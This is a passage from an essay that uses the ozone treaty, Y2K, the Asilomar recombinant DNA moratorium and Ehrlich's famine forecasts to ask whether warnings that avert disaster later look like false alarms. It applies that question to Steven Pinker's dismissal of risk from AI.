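This is an equally good objection to presenting Clauset's 43% as a firm forecast and to inferring from eight decades without a world war that the risk is small. Pinker also argues that people's guesses about doom tend to be too high, because vivid dangers come easily to mind and gloomy commentators seem serious. He may be right about commentators, but short records of heavy-tailed harms usually lead to estimates that are too low. In the imaginary region, for example, the records from seven decades out of eight would give an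 average of 10,000 deaths per war.

Uncertainty about the probability also matters when people decide what to do. Someone who thinks the yearly risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should plan for 0.55%, more than five times the lower figure. The uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for precautions, though it is not evidence that a disaster will happen.

Pinker's best reply is that precautions can be dangerous too. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist helped set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. These cases are reasons to distrust precautions that risk a war, but much weaker reasons to oppose precautions such as reliable communications between rival governments, which cost little and would do no harm if the danger turned out to be small.

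## The ozone layer, where a warning led to action

In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of a group of useful chemicals because scientists expected them to destroy ozone, a gas high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet (UV) radiation. This precaution was much more expensive than a communications link between rivals, and it worked. Optimists can count this as a success, but how far it supports their argument depends on what would have happened if governments had ignored the scientists.

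### A refrigerant that seemed safe

Early household refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 a team led by Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, found a replacement in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs do not burn and are hardly toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by breathing in the vapour and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later put CFCs in air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays.

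CFCs are safe to breathe because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they build up. The British scientist James Lovelock detected them in the air over the Atlantic, but in 1973 he wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard.

Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases end up. They published their answer in *Nature* in June 1974:

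1. CFC molecules drift up into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that holds most of the ozone.
2. UV radiation there is strong enough to break them apart, which releases chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

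The chlorine atom can then repeat the process, destroying about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. With less ozone, more UV radiation reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

By 1974, people had used CFCs for more than forty years without any known harm to the atmosphere. That record was misleading, because every year of apparently safe use added more chlorine to the air, and past use alone could not have revealed the danger. Rowland and Molina found it by working out how CFCs would release chlorine in the stratosphere and destroy ozone.

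### Thirteen years from warning to treaty

Before the paper came out, Rowland sent it to Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist in Stockholm who had shown that nitrogen oxides can also destroy ozone. Crutzen invited him to lecture there in April 1974, as Rowland (1995) recalled in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*. (The two men and Molina shared the chemistry prize that year.)

CFC manufacturers objected that the theory was unproven. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. The manufacturers' position resembles the claim that people who warn about AI bear the burden of proof. But the main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly 50 to 100 years, so by the time the damage was clear enough to convince a sceptical manufacturer, decades of further damage would have been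 unavoidable.

According to the American Institute of Physics, the evidence by 1976 prompted the United States to ban CFCs in aerosol sprays after 1978 as a precaution, without waiting for proof. Substitutes for CFCs in sprays already existed. But other uses of CFCs grew, and world production stayed at about a million tons a year from 1974 to 1990.

In 1985 Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica in October 1984 had fallen to nearly half its level in the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". The 1974 theory was right about the cause, but it implied a gradual loss because it did not include reactions on particles in the very cold clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. These reactions turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly once sunlight returns in spring.

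Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists generally agreed that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The original treaty only required developed countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Later amendments required a phase-out. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman told American senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. Within weeks, after a new scientific review, the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

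The treaty also has a fund to help developing countries replace the chemicals. In November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported that governments had just agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Every country has ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count. Recovery is slow because the old gases remain in the air. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies continue. The Antarctic date is 79 years after the treaty. In the Antarctic stratosphere, the level of ozone-depleting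 substances has come about a third of the way back down from its peak around 2000.

The Antarctic ozone layer may recover later than projected. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers now estimate recovery in the 2070s. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full 2026 assessment for release at the end of the year.

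The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026). An unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica, trapped the cold air in which the clouds form. NOAA and NASA scientists think the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

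The recovery also depends on continued monitoring. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. At the November 2026 meeting, governments could not agree on how to set up monitoring stations in the regions that lack them.

### Models of a world without the treaty

How much the treaty achieved depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, so atmospheric scientists simulate it with "world avoided" models. They run the same model of the atmosphere twice, once with the emissions the treaty allows and once with emissions that keep growing, and take the difference as the treaty's estimated effect. They can test the model's chemistry and physics against measurements of the real atmosphere, but they have to assume how fast emissions would have grown without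 the treaty.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world without regulation, using a model in which chemistry, radiation and winds affect one another. By 2065 the simulated world had lost about two-thirds of the ozone it had in 1980. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone barely changed until about 2053, then collapsed to near zero by 2058. Ozone loss had altered the winds and cooled the tropical air until the ozone-destroying reactions now seen in the Antarctic began there too. By 2060 the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

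If CFCs had never been regulated, someone measuring ozone only in the tropical lower stratosphere would have seen reassuring data for about eighty years after 1974, before ozone there collapsed over the next five.

The model left out the extra CFCs' warming effect on the sea surface, as a geoscience blogger noted in All-geo's *It's official*. In *The Montreal protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, Young, Harper and colleagues (2021) modelled more of the steps, estimating how much extra UV radiation would reach plants, how much it would stunt them, and how much less carbon plants and soils would then hold. By the end of this century, the loss would be 325–690 billion tonnes of carbon, which would add 115–235 parts per million of carbon dioxide to the air and raise temperatures by 0.5–1.0°C. CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark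 CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5°C.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the treaty's effect on Americans' health using a model that combines ozone measurements, emissions scenarios and population data. The table shows how many cases two versions of the treaty would prevent, compared with a world without controls, among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. The figures for the original treaty come from a summary by UCAR, an American consortium for atmospheric research.

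| Treaty | Skin cancers prevented | Skin cancer deaths prevented | Cataracts prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| As signed in 1987 | 223 million | 1.0 million | 30 million |
| With later amendments | 443 million | 2.3 million | 63 million |

The figure of 443 million is larger than the current US population because it covers people born over 210 years. The original treaty would still have allowed runaway ozone depletion, so about half the benefit came from governments later tightening it.

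These numbers are less certain than they look. According to the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change*, Young's team assumed that CFC use would have kept growing by 3% a year. At that rate, production would have been ten times higher in 2065 than in 1987. Actual production was flat from 1974 to 1990, though partly because the warning had already cut the use of aerosols. The health estimates also become doubtful late in the century. Julia Lee-Taylor, a co-author of the study behind them, said in a press release quoted in CTV News' *International treaty signed in 1987 to save ozone layer* that UV levels would have tripled by 2080, and that the calculations start to break down after that because nobody has ever seen such conditions.

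A bigger problem is that people would surely have acted before 2065. Once skin cancer rates soared in Europe and North America, voters would have demanded a ban. Paul Young accepts this possibility, saying in Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* that "we can hope" the world would never have reached the simulated catastrophe. A treaty that came late or asked for less is a more realistic comparison. Mongabay's *In saving the ozone layer we avoided even more intense global warming* (2021) quotes Young's team on using ozone to study such delays. A ban in 2020 would have prevented much of the damage in the models, but the gases already released would have gone on destroying ozone for decades. The 1974 warning therefore deserves less credit than it would for preventing the whole catastrophe, but still a great deal.

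### Why a successful warning looks mistaken

A self-defeating warning prompts the action that stops it from coming true, so it looks mistaken afterwards. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes will fail within a month. She replaces them, and they work all year. Anyone who looks only at the forecast and the outcome will conclude that the mechanic was an alarmist.

The ozone case invites the same mistake. An observer who counts only outcomes will see that refrigerators and air conditioners spread across the world, that scientists predicted widespread harm from their chemicals, and that most of the harm never came. He will score ozone as a success for technology and a failed alarm, although the outcome depended on governments believing the alarm. If he collects enough cases like it, he may argue as follows:

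1. Experts have often warned that a technology would cause a disaster.
2. Most of these disasters did not happen.
3. Therefore such warnings are usually wrong.
4. Therefore people can safely ignore the warnings about AI.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Rowland and Molina warned of what would happen *if* people went on releasing CFCs. People stopped, so the fact that the full disaster did not happen is no evidence that the warning was wrong. To reach step 3, the observer would have to remove from his list every warning that people acted on, or estimate what would have happened if they had not acted.

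The ozone case is good evidence for a different inference, that because societies have responded to serious warnings before, they will probably respond again. This is mechanism-based induction. NASA Earth Observatory quotes Richard Stolarski, a co-author of the 2009 model, as saying that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it has. But this inference gives no reason to dismiss a warning, because the mechanism is people taking warnings seriously. If the negotiators of 1987 had assumed that the ozone scare would pass as earlier environmental scares had, they would have removed the cause of the good outcome they were counting on.

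Pinker draws a sound inference from the ozone hole. He lists it, along with atmospheric nuclear testing, among the global challenges that the world "has dealt with", and argues that climate change and nuclear war can be solved too, though this will take "enormous amounts of persuasion, pressure, and will". In the same essay, however, he groups extinction by AI with the Y2K computer bug, a disputed example of a false alarm. His ozone example therefore offers little comfort about AI unless people take the warning about it more seriously than he did in that essay.

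Anyone whose forecast of disaster fails can claim that the warning prevented it. The ozone warning has stronger support than that, because much of the evidence for it does not depend on the disaster that never came. Chemists measured the reactions that destroy ozone in laboratories. The ozone hole appeared while CFC production was still high, and in 1987 research aircraft flying into it found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. A warning without such evidence deserves less credit when nothing happens, even if people took precautions.

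### How much was luck

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) considered what would have happened if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone dozens of times more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. He thought the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause or had the instruments to measure it. Since nobody had considered the effect of either element on the ozone layer before 1974, he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

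Crutzen's alternative was less likely than what happened. Bromine is much scarcer than chlorine and costs more, so manufacturers had a commercial reason to prefer chlorine. But they did not choose it to protect the ozone layer, and they did make some bromine compounds, including fire-extinguisher gases that the treaty also controls. His example supports Bostrom's claim about luck better than the imaginary bomb made of glass and metal does, because chemists know how bromine behaves.

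Other unplanned circumstances helped. The worst damage appeared first over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives and a few scientists happened to have been measuring ozone for decades. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and they could develop substitutes to sell instead. This luck gave people time, and they deserve credit for using it. Developed countries did not end most CFC production until 1996, 22 years after the warning. The same response would have been too slow for a danger that became irreversible in ten years.

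## Y2K and recombinant DNA, where the feared disaster did not come

Chemists could show that CFCs destroy ozone without waiting for the ozone layer to collapse. The alarms over Y2K and recombinant DNA are harder to judge. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the Y2K computer fault, which then caused little trouble. In the mid-1970s biologists halted some of their own recombinant DNA experiments for fear of creating a new disease, and no such disease appeared. The precautions may have worked, or there may have been little to guard against, and the outcome would look much the same in either case.

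### The two-digit year

Early programmers often stored only the last two digits of a year, so that 1975 became 75. Storage was expensive, and they expected someone to replace their programs long before 2000. Many were still running in the 1990s and would treat the year 00 as 1900. People called this the millennium bug, or Y2K.

Pinker supposed that the programs would crash because they divided something by the number of years since 1900, and complained that nobody had explained why a program would do that. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives more ordinary reasons for programs to fail. Programs constantly sort dates, compare them and subtract one from another. In 1999, a computer storing years as two digits could treat a bank card expiring in 01 as having expired 98 years earlier. Such errors began well before 2000. In 1992, a 104-year-old American, born in 88, received an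 invitation to join a class of four-year-olds.

Software has always had faults, but the Y2K bug could strike many systems at once. The most alarming forecasts concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and power stations, which engineers could not easily reprogram. People feared blackouts, lost bank records and plane crashes.

Pinker puts the worldwide cost of preparing for Y2K at $100 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gives that figure as the US Commerce Department's estimate for the United States alone. Its worldwide estimates are $320 billion and $500 billion. The $500 billion estimate came from a *Newsweek* journalist, and nobody has a reliable total.

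### Elephant repellent

Pinker compares the Y2K programmers to a man in an old joke who sells a powder that keeps elephants away. When a customer objects that there are no elephants for thousands of miles, the man replies that this proves how well it works. The programmers likewise took credit for averting a disaster that, in Pinker's view, was never coming.

The salesman's evidence is weak. Suppose someone thinks an alarm is equally likely to be genuine or false, and that precautions would prevent a genuine disaster 90% of the time. If everyone takes precautions and nothing happens, the chance that the alarm was genuine falls only from 50% to 47%, because that outcome was certain if the alarm was false and 90% likely if it was genuine.

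Now suppose another group ignored the warning, and that a real hazard would have left such a group unharmed only 10% of the time. If nothing happens to this group either, that alone cuts the chance that the hazard was real from 50% to 9%.

Investigators can therefore test for a false alarm by checking how groups that did not act fared. If no such group exists, they can look for later evidence on the hazard itself, such as what an unrepaired machine does when the date changes.

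### Countries and firms that did little

Pinker applies the first part of this test to Y2K. He says many countries and small businesses did not prepare and had no problems either. He was in New Zealand at midnight, and the telephone still worked.

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had argued in newspapers before the date that the danger was exaggerated, made the comparison in detail. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) recounts that Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999 and that most of Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. In November 1999 a British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Nothing serious happened in any of these countries. If old software was the danger, the countries with the oldest systems and the least preparation should have suffered most.

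The limited damage surprised the people who had run the repairs. In a press report from the time, *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter on an international Y2K group, said that they had expected "some significant blowouts" and were all trying to understand why the damage wasn't worse.

Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their programs had to handle the new date early. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to raise the alarm, expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999 and most of the rest in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin reasoned that the best forecast for 2000 was also about zero. This is a fair challenge to Gartner's timetable, but organisations had been repairing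 their most important systems first, so the lack of reported critical failures in 1999 did not show what would have happened without repairs.

The comparison between countries has a similar weakness, because the supposedly unprepared ones had made some repairs too. Thomas, who led Deloitte's Y2K consulting business and so had a stake in the answer, cites an estimate that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone. That was about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States, using telephone lines as a rough measure of how much each country relied on computers.

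Countries that started late also got more for their money. By then, suppliers had corrected products they sold worldwide, and programmers had written tools to find and fix the faults automatically, which cut the cost of repairing a line of code from $1 to $2 in 1996 to a few cents. The Senate committee adds that much of the work abroad happened in the last two months of 1999, and that some organisations simply turned their clocks back or put extra staff on standby. It also suspected that governments kept quiet about failures, since 32 countries reported no incidents to the official international website although reliable news services had reported some in those countries.

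An unvaccinated child in a vaccinated town may escape measles, but we can learn little about the vaccine from her good health. If other people's repairs similarly gave the unprepared countries a 60% chance of escaping a genuine hazard, instead of the 10% assumed above, their escape would lower the chance that the alarm was genuine only from 50% to about 38%.

Quiggin has two replies. He asks why Australia, if it could have relied on other countries' repairs, did not do so and save much of its A$12 billion. He also argues that if shared repairs were enough, it cannot have been essential for every organisation to check every device it owned. The second reply is stronger, and it counts against the consultants who had offices testing fax machines and microwave ovens. The first works for Australia, but not every country could have waited for the others, because somebody had to pay for the original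 repairs.

### What testing found

Some of the best evidence on the hazard itself dates from three weeks before the deadline. The computer scientist Ross Anderson sat on the Y2K committee of Cambridge University, which had about 150 departments, institutes and colleges whose work ranged from treating patients to running particle accelerators. In 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5%, and fear of Y2K was one reason he bought a secluded country house with a well and a wood-fired stove.

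In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) reports that the university's survey found no fault that would have seriously harmed its work if staff had ignored it until January. For example, if an electronic door lock failed, someone could replace it with an ordinary one in half an hour. He concludes that a small business owner who did nothing was probably acting rationally.

His finding does not extend to the suppliers, though. Some of the university's scanners and other expensive equipment would have failed without new software from the manufacturers, and he excluded these machines when he judged how much the remaining faults mattered. Cambridge needed to do little itself because other people had already done the work.

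Elsewhere, engineers found worse faults by setting clocks forward. When a Swedish utility did this in 1998, the computers could not recognise the date and shut down a nuclear reactor. Shutting down is the safe response, but losing several reactors on a winter night could leave a country short of power. According to Thomas, the British army's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired, and the US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering.

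The most frightening part of the Y2K forecast concerned embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of them to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Quiggin's explanation was that a chip that depended on the date would already have failed whenever someone changed its battery.

Some systems did go wrong in 2000. Most of the faults were trivial, such as a $91,250 bill for a video that a customer in New York State appeared to have kept for a century. The worst fault Thomas describes was in a program that nine British hospitals used to screen pregnant women for the risk of Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it miscalculated the women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results. Some women at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed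 that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

This case shows the limits of "fix on failure", the policy that Quiggin recommends for most systems. Waiting for a fault to appear is sensible when everyone can see it and nobody is hurt, as with the video bill, but not when a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Quiggin accepts part of this. *Y2K*, written 25 years afterwards, exempts critical systems that depend on exact timing, and in the comments below the article he agreed that it had been important to fix satellite navigation. He still thinks that most of the money was wasted, and neither Australia nor the United States seriously tried to find out whether it was.

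Y2K was a real fault, but its dangers were greatly exaggerated. Civilisation was probably never likely to collapse, and many organisations paid for checks they did not need. But Pinker's verdict that the threat was "barely more serious" than the lettering on a street prophet's sandwich board does not fit the test results.

Pinker likens extinction by AI to Y2K partly because he thinks people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would not be so foolish as to give it control of everything without testing it. Y2K was unusually easy to test. Engineers knew the date and the fault, and they could test for it by setting a clock forward, because a clock behaves the same way in a test as it does when the date actually arrives. Nobody can yet run such a test for the arrival of a system more capable than its testers. A forum post, *Y2K*, draws the opposite lesson and presents the repairs as a model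 for people trying to make AI safe.

### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some laboratory animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and he postponed the experiment.

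In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have put DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses into bacteria. The letter argued that nobody knew whether these experiments were dangerous, and that researchers should find out before going ahead. Researchers appear to have complied.

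About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. They wanted secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines along these lines. The guidelines set out four levels of laboratory security and banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous.

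Evidence on the hazard came in over the next few years. British researchers had already found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived only a few days in the guts of volunteers who swallowed it. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot edit out, so a random animal gene would rarely work inside a bacterium. Government scientists then carried out one of the experiments people had feared, in a high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice. The mice did not catch the virus. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

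No large group of scientists ignored the warning about recombinant DNA, so there was no comparison group for those who followed it. The argument that the warning was mostly a false alarm is still stronger than the same argument about Y2K, because it rests on experiments that tested the feared event directly.

James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. He and others thought the rules had held back useful research for years to prevent an imaginary danger. The rules did delay research, but scientists had bacteria producing human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

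Precautions can be worthwhile even if the feared danger turns out not to exist, just as a house survey is worth paying for even if the house is sound. In 1974 nobody could have said with confidence that tumour genes in gut bacteria were harmless, and scientists worked under the precautions while doing the experiments that settled the question. Much of the caution was needed to find out, but some was avoidable. The test on volunteers did not require a moratorium, and by June 1977, eighteen months before the rules changed, experts had agreed that the laboratory strain could not be turned into an epidemic one.

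The experiments also showed safety only for what they tested, so the harmlessness of the laboratory *E. coli* is weak evidence that engineered viruses are safe. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice reported that adding a single mouse gene to the mousepox virus had made it kill mice that were naturally resistant, and even some that had been vaccinated. Asilomar's organisers had also left deliberate misuse off the agenda, at a time when the Soviet Union was building a secret biological weapons programme that came to use genetic engineering.

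Biologists could postpone their experiments without losing much and learn more in the meantime, but Y2K programmers had a fixed deadline of 1 January 2000. This is one reason the Y2K response cost so much more, since organisations had to repair many systems before anyone knew which of them mattered.

### What false alarms cost

Even so, a warning that turns out to be wrong can do harm. Pinker cites the missile gap and the invasion of Iraq as examples. He also argues that people have a limited supply of money, brainpower and anxiety, and that exotic dangers distract them from climate change and nuclear war. He fears that warnings of disaster make people fatalistic, too. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks so grim that people must focus on looking after themselves and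 those they love.

Y2K offers more direct evidence that alarm can itself cause harm. Anderson thought the main direct risk to Britain was public panic. One medical practice began giving vulnerable patients 90 days' worth of medicine instead of 30, and if every practice had done the same, supplies would quickly have run out. About 370,000 people in Britain depended on insulin. The shortage did not happen, but alarm would have been its only cause.

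Alarms can also grow because nobody gains by doubting them. Quiggin points out that a manager who spent too much on Y2K ran little risk of blame, while one who spent too little could expect a lawsuit if anything broke. He suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did when it considered new saints. This would be useful for AI too, although the companies that sell AI already have a strong reason to play down its dangers.

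The most detailed reply to Pinker came from Phil (now Émile) Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival. In 2018, Torres went through Pinker's chapter on the subject almost line by line. Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, calls the rebuttal "crushing", though Häggström has also written a paper with Torres.

Torres objects that the claims about Iraq were political and relied on selected intelligence, so those claims are weak evidence about scientists' warnings. Ignoring an alarm can also be disastrous, as when British leaders underestimated Hitler in the 1930s. On distraction, Torres noted in 2018 that scholars had published less about human extinction than about dung beetles, though AI risk has since become a much larger subject. On fatalism, Torres answers that hardly any serious researcher says humanity is doomed. Most warn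 as a doctor does, telling the patient what will happen unless he changes his habits.

Torres also accuses Pinker of using sources selectively. The short *New York Times* article that Pinker cites on Y2K concluded that there had been legitimate concerns as well as hype. A writer whom Pinker quotes on the appeal of apocalyptic thinking told Torres that the remark was out of context and that he did believe in the ecological danger.

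Torres is right that Iraq is a poor match for a scientific warning, and so is the missile gap. Asilomar is a closer comparison, and its downside was a few years of slower research. The dispute over fatalism is harder to settle. Pinker's survey shows that people who are gloomy about the future are more likely to want to look after their own families, but not that warnings cause people to give up. Torres replies with examples of individuals, including a researcher who works on feeding people after a global catastrophe because he takes the danger seriously. Neither has evidence on what warnings do to most people.

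Exaggeration also makes later warnings easier to dismiss. Thomas admits that suppliers, consultants and headline writers overstated the Y2K threat, partly to get managers to act. He complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change.

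## Famine forecasts and the list of failed predictions

People who dismiss warnings by pointing to Y2K often mention overpopulation too. They usually have in mind the forecasts of Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who died in March 2026 at 93.

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. A revised edition in 1971 extended the period to the end of the 1980s but otherwise kept the forecast.

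His argument started from compound growth. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years, and many poor countries were on course to double in 20 to 25. Such a country would need to double its food, roads and doctors in that time just to stay as poor as it was. By his account, food production in poor countries had lagged behind population growth since about 1958, and in 1966 the average person in the world had 2% less to eat than the year before. Population growth could end only through fewer births or more deaths. He saw no sign that families in poor countries were getting smaller, so he expected more deaths.

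### Famine deaths since 1968

Ehrlich was roughly right about how many people there would be but wrong about what would happen to them. World population doubled in about 43 years and has reached 8.3 billion. According to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), farmers now produce over a third more calories per person than in the 1960s, and the world death rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023.

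Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past* reports that famines commonly killed more than 10 million people a decade from the late nineteenth century until the 1960s, and now kill one to two million a decade. Famines still killed over a million people between 2020 and 2023. World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* found that new famines with more than 100,000 deaths have broken out at a remarkably steady rate over the past 150 years, so the death toll fell mostly because each famine killed fewer people.

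Ehrlich later told Voice of America that the world had a "dispersed famine" instead, in which 10 to 15 million people a year die who would have survived on an adequate diet. This defence has some basis in the book, which forecast at least 10 million starvation deaths in each year of the 1970s. But the book also cited an estimate that 10 to 20 million people were already starving to death each year, so his minimum forecast could have come true without conditions getting worse. The dispersed famine defence does not apply to his forecast that the death rate would rise.

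### Better crops

Optimists usually credit two mechanisms for averting the predicted famines. The first is the Green Revolution, the spread of higher-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America from the 1960s. Traditional wheat grows tall, and with a lot of fertiliser its ears get heavy enough to pull the stalks over and spoil the crop. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, bred short, stiff-stemmed wheat that could carry the extra grain and resist disease. Breeders in the Philippines did something similar with rice. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

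Ehrlich knew about the new varieties, but wrote in 1971 that they could provide "only a decade or two" in which to stop population growth. Borlaug held a similar view. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that the Green Revolution could feed people for three decades, but that its success would not last unless population growth slowed.

In 2003 the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated what would have happened if farmers in developing countries had received no new crop varieties after 1965. By 2000 their yields would have been about a fifth lower and food prices 35–66% higher, and people in those countries would have eaten 13–14% fewer calories. Hunger would have been widespread, but it probably would not have killed hundreds of millions of people. In the model, higher prices lead farmers elsewhere to plant more, which makes up for part of the lost harvest.

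Funders supported some of this research because they feared famine. The Rockefeller Foundation started its programme in Mexico in 1943, and by the early 1950s its advisers were arguing that hungry, crowded countries would turn to communism. President Lyndon Johnson held back grain shipments during the Indian drought of 1965–66 partly to make India invest more in farming. Nobody can say how much of the funding was due to fear, because the same people also wanted allies, and Mexico's government wanted to stop importing wheat. But without the fear, there would probably have been less research, and it would have come later.

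Ehrlich claimed some of the credit, saying that measures taken after he and others raised the issue had reduced large famines. His book came too late to have prompted the main breakthrough, since India had already imported thousands of tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966, but the book may have helped to raise money for later research. His forecast doesn't qualify as a self-defeating warning like the one about ozone, because he said famine would come whatever anyone did.

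Higher yields are also only part of the reason famines kill fewer people. Our World in Data's *Why do far fewer people die in famines today* describes the role of food supply per person as "often overemphasised" and gives better health as another cause. China's famine of 1959–61, the deadliest on record, was largely the result of government policy. Plant breeding also can't do much for a besieged city. The famine researcher Alex de Waal, whom Voronoi cites, calls the fall in deaths one of the great unacknowledged triumphs of our lifetime, but thinks that whether it continues depends largely on war.

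### What the alarm cost

Fear of famine helped raise money for better wheat, but it also encouraged governments to control births by force. Ehrlich wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". The Los Angeles Times column *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) quotes the journalist Charles Mann on what followed. Health workers in Egypt, Pakistan and South Korea, among others, earned more for each contraceptive coil they inserted, and doctors sterilised millions of people, often under coercion. India alone sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77.

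Indian officials had promoted family planning since the 1950s, so Ehrlich did not start these programmes, but he did urge rich countries to support coercion. In the column *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, Demsas (2026) objected in December that a tribute in the journal PNAS had called Ehrlich a "visionary" without mentioning his support for coercion.

This case supports Pinker's view that false alarms can do great harm better than the invasion of Iraq does, because a scientist raised the alarm. But the harm came from one remedy. Someone who shared all of Ehrlich's fears could have spent the money on plant breeding and voluntary contraception, which would have been worthwhile even if Ehrlich was wrong.

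### Prices and the bet on five metals

The second mechanism is the price system. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it or switch to something else, and mining companies look for more. Known reserves of a metal are the deposits that companies have found and can mine at a profit, so reserves can grow even as companies mine them. Companies knew of 19 billion tonnes of iron ore in 1950 and mined 37.6 billion over the next fifty years, according to the Hoover Institution. By 2000, reserves were 140 billion tonnes.

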